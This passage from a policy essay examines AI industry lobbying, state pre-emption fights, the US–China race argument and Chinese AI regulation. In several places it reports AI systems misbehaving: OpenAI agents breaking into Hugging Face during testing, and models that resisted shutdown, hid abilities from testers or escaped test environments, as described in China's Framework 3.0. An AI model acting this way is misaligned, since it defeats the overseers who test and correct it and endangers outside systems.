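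Both networks became more cautious after that. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The close race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where it and an allied group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

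Public First did not do much better. In a Florida House race it spent $857,426 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with $259,574. It also backed the winning senator in Nebraska, but with only about $270,000.

A high win rate would not have shown much influence either, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Both networks followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, which claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

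The elections fit Stigler's theory poorly. His argument assumes that each member of the public loses too little from a policy to pay attention. Data centres changed that because people could connect the industry with a building near their homes and a higher electricity bill. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. People who oppose a data centre don't necessarily support testing frontier models, but their opposition made taking the industry's money a liability for candidates.

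### The attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption of state laws is the issue on which it is easiest to compare what the companies asked for with what they got. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. It argued that hundreds of different state bills would slow American companies down and help China.

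In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times, calling ten years without state rules "too blunt" and proposing a national law that would make developers publish their safety practices. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband and then by shortening it to five years. On 1 July they removed it by 99 votes to 1.

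Republican leaders tried again in the autumn but failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost funds. Birhane and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as banning state regulation of AI. The order also directed Sacks and another adviser to draft a law for Congress, and the White House published recommendations for one in March 2026.

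Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. California's law took effect on schedule, and Illinois adopted a stricter one, so the order did not deter every state. The outcome for each side was roughly as follows:

| Who | What they asked for | What they had by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules in return for voluntary federal cooperation | Voluntary federal tests, but no relief |
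| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | A ten-year ban on state AI rules | No ban, but a federal threat to sue states |
| Leading the Future and its donors | One light national standard | No national standard |
| Anthropic | No ban, and a national transparency law | State transparency laws, but no national one |

Anthropic came closest to getting what it wanted, but it gained only a small advantage over its rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published their own safety frameworks, so the state laws mostly required them to continue what they already did voluntarily. The companies that lost the vote had more to gain from preventing future laws than from avoiding these ones.

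Pre-emption doesn't necessarily weaken regulation, since a federal law as strict as the state laws would only remove duplicate work. The ten-year ban, however, would have removed state protections without replacing them with a federal rule. A company can therefore defend a request for one national rule much more easily if it also says what the rule should require.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

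In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that people were right to be afraid of AI as well as hopeful about it. Sacks, then still at the White House, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. By then California had passed a law that Anthropic had endorsed, which made this accusation more specific than the one Sacks made a year later against Amodei's call for pacing.

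Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He pointed out that California's law exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and noted that the Senate had rejected the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation almost unanimously.

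Some evidence supports Sacks. Anthropic runs a large campaign for regulation. It spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, in addition to its gifts to Public First's nonprofit. A company known for caution can also profit from public concern about safety, since worried customers may prefer its products. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, gave the general reason for suspicion in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post report: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Of the rules Anthropic supports, strict limits on selling advanced chips to China fit this description best, because they directly hinder Chinese developers. Sacks did not mention these limits. There is also a security argument for them, which has to be judged separately.

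The claim about startups is much weaker, because of the exemption that Amodei cited. Anthropic's conduct in 2024 also fits it badly. California's legislature was then considering a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. After getting much of what it asked for, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it. A company trying to keep startups out would have had little reason to make the bill less strict, whereas Anthropic behaved much as a company would if it wanted regulation it could easily comply with.

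Anthropic was not mainly responsible for the states' activity either. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 before the company took a position on it, and many state AI bills cover subjects such as deepfakes and automated hiring, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings.

The remaining accusation, fear-mongering, depends on whether the warnings are exaggerated, and Anthropic's interest in being believed doesn't settle that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year after Sacks made the charge. The break-in makes warnings about uncontrolled AI systems more credible, but it doesn't confirm the most extreme ones. Clark and Amodei may also be sincere and still benefit from their warnings, which would make Anthropic both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

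### Barriers to entry or weaker rules

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving regulatory capture requires showing a definite public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate action by industry that plausibly caused the shift. The claim that frontier companies have captured regulation to keep out newcomers does not meet the second requirement, because the three state laws put no serious barrier in a newcomer's way. The requested antitrust exemption could create such a barrier if Congress granted it on bad terms, but Congress has not granted it so far.

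There is more evidence of attempts to block or weaken rules. The ten-year ban easily meets the third requirement because the companies asked and lobbied for it. It does not meet the second because the Senate voted it down, so it was at most an attempt at corrosive capture. The companies could also argue that avoiding 50 different sets of rules served the public, although that argument supports a national standard better than it supports having no rules.

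New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a completed case of regulatory capture. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. If the legislature's version represented the public interest, these changes moved policy away from it and towards the industry. But Hochul also wanted to bring New York into line with California, and consistent rules have some value to the public too. Her correspondence with the companies might show whether the lobbying or the wish for consistency mattered more.

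Nvidia increased its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the reversal of a White House ban on selling advanced chips to China among the rewards for large spenders. The timing suggests that lobbying may have helped, but the administration also had its own trade and foreign-policy reasons. In Europe, Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Industry took part in the drafting, so it had an opportunity to influence the code. Comparing the drafts could show whether particular deletions followed particular requests.

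The companies are not united. In the New York primary, nearly twice as much AI money supported a safety law's author as opposed him, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Still, the largest companies and Leading the Future's donors have mostly pushed for fewer or weaker state rules, and even Anthropic asked for a lighter bill in 2024. The evidence up to December 2026 therefore supports a suspicion of corrosive capture better than a suspicion that safety rules are a barrier against startups, though it proves neither.

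## Whether American restraint would help China

The race argument is the most common objection to binding American rules on frontier AI. It has four premises:

1. The rules would slow American developers materially.
2. China would not slow down too.
3. If the United States lost its lead, it would lose a great deal of power for a long time.
4. That loss would outweigh the harm the rules prevent.

The argument works against a particular rule only if all four conditions hold for that rule. A law that requires a few days of paperwork from developers will not let China overtake them, and a small loss of power would not justify leaving a serious danger unaddressed.

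Trump's version of the argument, that "whoever wins AI wins", is based on the value of winning. In late September he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

Sacks is more concerned with delay. In August 2026 he warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He said models would have to wait in line for testing and approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

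Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country could win the AI race either by building superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of doing both, and that China is already ahead in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

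Anthropic also believes America's lead in AI matters a great deal. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of this century (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic and its critics therefore disagree mainly about what would endanger that lead.

### Which rules would slow American developers

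Some rules are worth having whatever China does. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) compares them to limits on air pollution. The United States has good reason to clean up its own power plants without waiting for China, because the people who breathe the smoke are American. Greenhouse gases are a harder case because they do harm everywhere, but Sunstein thinks waiting is probably still a mistake, since cutting emissions brings some benefits at home.

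American law already makes AI companies liable for libel, fraud and trespass, and it would be odd to suspend that liability until China passed similar laws. Sunstein would go further and create an agency to protect Americans against serious domestic risks, as long as it did not stifle desirable innovation or endanger American interests. He says a measure against AI cyberattacks, for example, might backfire by also holding back the AI that defends against them.

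Matt Reardon, commenting on the essay, accepted that some domestic rules are worthwhile. But he replied that the current dispute is over rules strict enough to protect against existential risks, and that those rules would restrain the same work that might win the race. This is a fair description of the main proposals. Amodei fears that a group of AI agents could take over the internet, and the FRONTIER Act, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a special category for "imminent catastrophic risk". A Chinese model could also cause such a disaster, and Americans would suffer from it.

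A rule that binds only American developers can still reduce a shared danger. Suppose American models account for three-quarters of the risk of a worldwide disaster, because they are the most capable, and Chinese models account for the rest. A rule that halved the American part would reduce the total by three-eighths, even if China did nothing. The benefit would disappear only if the rule drove so much frontier work to China that the risk from Chinese models rose by the same amount.

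How long a rule delays a release depends on what it requires. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois impose no wait. Testing takes longer, but developers already allow time for it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Trump's order of June 2026 asks for access up to 30 days before release, down from 90, according to R&D World. A compulsory test of about a month would therefore add little to what careful developers do now, unless the agency had too few testers and a queue formed. Sacks's objection is strongest against an approval regime with no deadline.

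Delaying a model's release also doesn't necessarily delay research. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by four American companies, begins by noting that the companies have sometimes launched models later in Europe or not at all. European customers have to wait or go without, but the companies' researchers can keep working on the next model.

Accidents cause delays too. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A rule that prevented such an incident might prevent as much delay as it caused. Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material strictly. This shows that safety rules and strategic success are compatible, but the comparison is loose, since the government ran the nuclear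 weapons programme itself and did not have to worry about a company losing customers.

### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the lead by taking a Chinese or open-weight model's test score and finding how long ago an American developer reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index of general ability, and the research group Epoch AI has its own index. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports its results. Dan Wang, who writes about China, gives an estimate but no method in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

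| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Import AI, citing AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models, hacking | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
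| Freedom Frequency | Leading developers in both countries | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

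A week later, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to turn 41 known weaknesses in a web browser's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. A government worried about military power should pay more attention to these results than to a ranking of web design.

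Public tests probably understate how far behind the follower is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated, because scores jump when developers release new models. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The lag is three months counting from July, but nine counting from January. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting a smooth line through the scores instead, which would give six months here. Raschka counts from the first public model to match or exceed the trailing model's score, so his method tends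 to understate the lag. He also warns that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

His figure also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, but only because no better model had replaced it in those 29 days.

Epoch AI's figures are hard to reconcile. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index, which it counts as four months. But its trend line shows the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both could be right if the frontier has recently been moving faster than the trend. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models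 can complete.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is less useful than giving it in months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7% in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but the percentage is misleading whoever reports it. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was therefore 8% behind, but readers couldn't tell from that figure that the gap was three months.

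Trends in the gap are no easier to project. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended one popular chart and got 3 December 2026 as the date when an open-weight model would reach the frontier, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that day.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity and that the gap is growing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that China has about a tenth of the American total, according to ChinaTechNews. Benchmarks don't capture the full value of this advantage, because even if both countries had equally good models, the one with seven times the computing power could run about seven times as many copies to write software, search for weaknesses or do research.

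### Chips, copying and stolen models

Export controls are the main reason for China's shortage of computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and it cannot legally sell them to China. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers made probably a hundred times as many of them. China has no comparable shortage of electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase.

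Anthropic would gain commercially if these controls held back its Chinese rivals, but others agree that the controls are effective. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but now expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to American ones. He adds that Beijing makes the shortage worse by pressing its developers to buy domestic chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and lists export controls among the causes.

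However, the controls have not clearly widened the lead in models. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

One reason is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend support to this charge. One possible explanation is that Claude's safeguards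 block most requests for attack code, which leaves a copier with few examples to learn from.

Anthropic claims that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and closed the remaining loopholes in chip sales and cloud access. The company would benefit from these measures, and its forecast assumes that Chinese developers would not find other ways to catch up, though they have done so before.

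If copying matters this much, China might slow down without choosing to. Beijing has its own AI rules and aims, but even if it wanted to go at full speed, slower progress in American models would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. The analysis that ChinaTechNews reports compares the two countries to a speedboat and the water skier it pulls. That exaggerates China's dependence, because Chinese developers do a great deal of original research.

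Theft of a model's weights would be a greater loss than distillation, because the thief would have the model itself, including abilities that the developer's filters normally block. The thief would still need chips to run it and skilled people to improve it, but the lead in that generation of models would be gone.

Security rules can therefore protect the lead even if they slow developers down. Suppose a rule on guarding weights delays each generation by 14 days, and a theft would erase a lead of 210 days. The rule saves more time than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 14 in 210, or about 7 percentage points, per generation. Without such a rule, a developer might spend too little on preventing theft, as with accidents, because it would bear its own lost sales but not the country's loss of military advantage.

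### An illustration of delay

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and its developers produce two generations of models a year. Each generation must wait 75 days for approval, and developers cannot start on the next one until they have it. They would then lose 150 days, or about five months of progress, every year. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

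Now suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying American models. In a year, American developers make seven months' worth of progress instead of twelve. Chinese developers still make six months' worth through their own work, but copying adds 3.5 months' worth instead of six. Their total is 9.5 months, so they gain 2.5 months a year on the Americans and need about 34 months to catch up. In practice they might need longer, because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

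The starting lead and the length of the wait matter as much as copying:

| Lead at the start | Wait per generation | Lead lasts, no copying | Lead lasts, half from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 75 days | 17 months | 34 months |
| 7 months | 30 days | 42 months | 84 months |
| 3 months | 75 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 30 days | 18 months | 36 months |

A 75-day wait would be very risky if the American lead were three months, which is close to Raschka's figure. If the lead were seven months and the wait 30 days, the United States would have years to negotiate with China or change the rule.

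All these figures assume that the wait delays training of the next model. If developers can train it while officials test the current one, each release comes 75 days late but research continues at full speed. The lead in released models drops once, from seven months to about four and a half, and then stays there. The lead in models built but not yet released does not shrink. Developers would still lose some revenue because of the wait, part of which they would have spent on chips.

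A rule that only delays releases also protects the public less. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It also would not slow a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei most. Restrictions on training or internal use would address these dangers more directly, but they are also the most likely to shorten America's lead.

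### What a lost lead would cost

A lead of a few months might bring lasting power if AI speeds up AI research. The developer with the best models would then improve them faster than its rivals improved theirs, and its lead would grow. Reardon describes this as a winner-take-all race that also carries a small chance of disaster for everyone, and says of both possibilities, "We just don't know."

There is little sign so far of a runaway leader. Epoch AI's measure of the gap has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023. But Amodei dates the recent acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026, so most of that data comes from a slower period. Raschka's December figure of 93 days suggests that the leaders had not yet pulled away, at least with their released models.

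If progress speeds up, the same lead in months will represent a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lead at twice the pace equals a 14-month lead at the old pace. This strengthens the case for protecting the lead, but it also means developers could slow down somewhat and still be further ahead in capability than before.

Power also depends on how countries use AI. Chhabra told the Senate that the United States could "sprint ahead" in building frontier models and still lose if its companies and armed forces were slow to adopt them. He said China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. A country with such industries might gain more from a six-month-old model than another country would from the newest one. The frontier lead is therefore a poor measure of who is winning, and losing a few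 months is less decisive than Trump's slogan implies.

Leavy is right that China leads in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. No binding American rule caused this, and OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to release their best weights. A demanding test for open-weight models could widen the gap by discouraging American developers from releasing them, so the objection applies more to that kind of rule than to pacing in general.

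Whether a rule is worth the risk of losing the lead depends on how bad that loss would be compared with the harm the rule prevents. Suppose a rule raises the chance of China taking the lead by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 1 point. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Somebody who expects the catastrophe to kill most of humanity will probably accept the rule, while somebody who expects a costly but temporary collapse of the internet may not. Supporters of the race argument seldom estimate how bad either outcome would be, and neither do most of their opponents.

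### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known mathematical treatment, reduces the same comparison to a single number. It models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

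A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Choosing a value for e therefore means judging how bad a Chinese victory would be.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice, known as a Nash equilibrium. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the reasoning is short. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two are equal when

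s = μ / (e × n)

or when s is 1, if the formula gives a higher number. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. Caution also increases with μ, because skill then matters more and skimping on precautions gains less.

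More surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose one level of safety for all cases. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take risks. Teams are always safest without any of this information. When enmity and μ are both low, however, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

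When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would have to accept so much risk to win that it prefers to let the leader finish. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If enmity is half as great, it chooses 0.8. In this model, a larger lead therefore allows more caution, which supports Anthropic's combination of strict chip controls and slower development and weighs against Trump's view that the lead is a reason not to slow down.

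The result about information concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, while Amodei wants independent evaluators to check how careful AI companies are, so the result is not an argument against letting evaluators in. The model also doesn't include agreements, which such checks could support. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would require.

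The model's percentages follow from simplifying assumptions, so they are not forecasts. It assumes a single race with one finish, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months and governments can change course in between. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which leaves out security measures that protect a lead, and that the follower cannot copy the leader. Most importantly for the dispute over American rules, the model does not include a government. A regulator that could bind both teams might move them to a safer outcome that neither would choose alone. But the United States can bind only its own developers, and how much that would achieve depends on how China would respond.

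## How the Chinese state directs and regulates AI

Sacks predicted that China would not adopt the constraints he opposes for American developers. China's rules are already stricter in one respect, because a company must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, which no American law requires. However, officials wrote most of these rules to control the content that models produce, and a developer can obey them and still build models as capable as its chips allow.

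### The rules in order

China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. Officials have instead issued a separate rule for each new kind of product. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. A standards committee called TC260 works out technical details under the CAC's guidance. Most of the dates below come from zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents.

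| Issued | Document | Main content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Services that can sway public opinion file their algorithms, from March 2022 | Binding |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Security assessment and registration before a public launch | Binding |
| March 2025 | Labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content, from September 2025 | Binding |
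| April 2025 | Security standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Tests of training data and answers | Recommended |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Monitoring and oversight of AI risks | Binding |
| April 2026 | Measures on human-like AI | Rules for companion chatbots, from July 2026 | Binding |
| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents | Filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors | Policy, with mandatory standards to follow |
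| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | A catalogue of risks and countermeasures | Guidance |
| October 2026 | Revised export catalogue | Bans and licences for some AI technology | Draft, but registration is compulsory |

Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it when they oversee companies. A developer that needs the same regulators to register its next product therefore has a good reason to follow the framework. American companies were in a similar position when they agreed to voluntary tests after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

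Enforcement has also become stricter. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a shift from writing rules to supervising companies, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links tougher enforcement to the labelling rules. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports, officials are preparing legislation and safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. The summary gives no timetable.

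### What a developer does before release

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the 2023 measures cover any public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. Its developer goes through four steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The 2024 version of the security standard ruled out any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content.
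2. **Test the answers.** The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so it cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.
3. **Apply for registration.** The CAC's provincial office examines the application and passes it to the national regulator.
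4. **Launch and monitor.** The developer labels the model's output, watches for problems and reports serious ones.

This approval regime for services offered to the public has delayed some products. Baidu, the search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect, though it probably needed some of that time to improve the product anyway. By March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services, so it was not using the process to limit the market to a few favoured companies.

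The measures do not cover models that a company only studies or uses internally. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it to build the next one, and the measures would not require any assessment. American federal law does not require permission for this either.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

A test designed for political content works badly for dangerous capabilities. A developer can later correct a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer about Taiwan one time in ten, but if a model gives usable instructions for a weapon at the same rate, somebody who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting them (1 − 0.9²⁰, if each attempt is independent). The question banks also measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they are a poor guide to the danger from an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

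Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that officials have so far understood safety mainly as regime security. For instance, one state-affiliated think tank's "content safety" benchmark includes questions on territorial sovereignty and major national policies.

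Officials have nevertheless become more concerned about catastrophic risks. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version of TC260's framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems outside it. The last example closely resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The framework also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

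However, the same document makes innovation the "first priority" and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop training. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, acknowledged the risk of losing control of general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Companies have made more specific promises. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to test models before release. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every planned open-weight model without the filters that protect its online service, and then assign it to one of three levels in each area of risk:

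| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and evidence of an ample safety margin |

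These levels are based on the idea that a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But the bar for L1 rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. If several companies followed the same policy, one company's risky release would make it easier for the others to release equally dangerous models. DeepSeek also set the policy itself and could drop it if it became too expensive.

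### Money, shares and chips

The Chinese state also steers developers as an investor, customer and landlord. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a developer of large models. Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. Ministries and state-owned companies also buy AI products, which gives officials the same kind of bargaining power the Pentagon has over American suppliers.

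These sums are small compared with the largest companies' own budgets. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the national fund. DeepSeek, China's best-known success, grew with money from its founder's hedge fund, so state investment cannot explain its rise, though it may have kept weaker developers in business.

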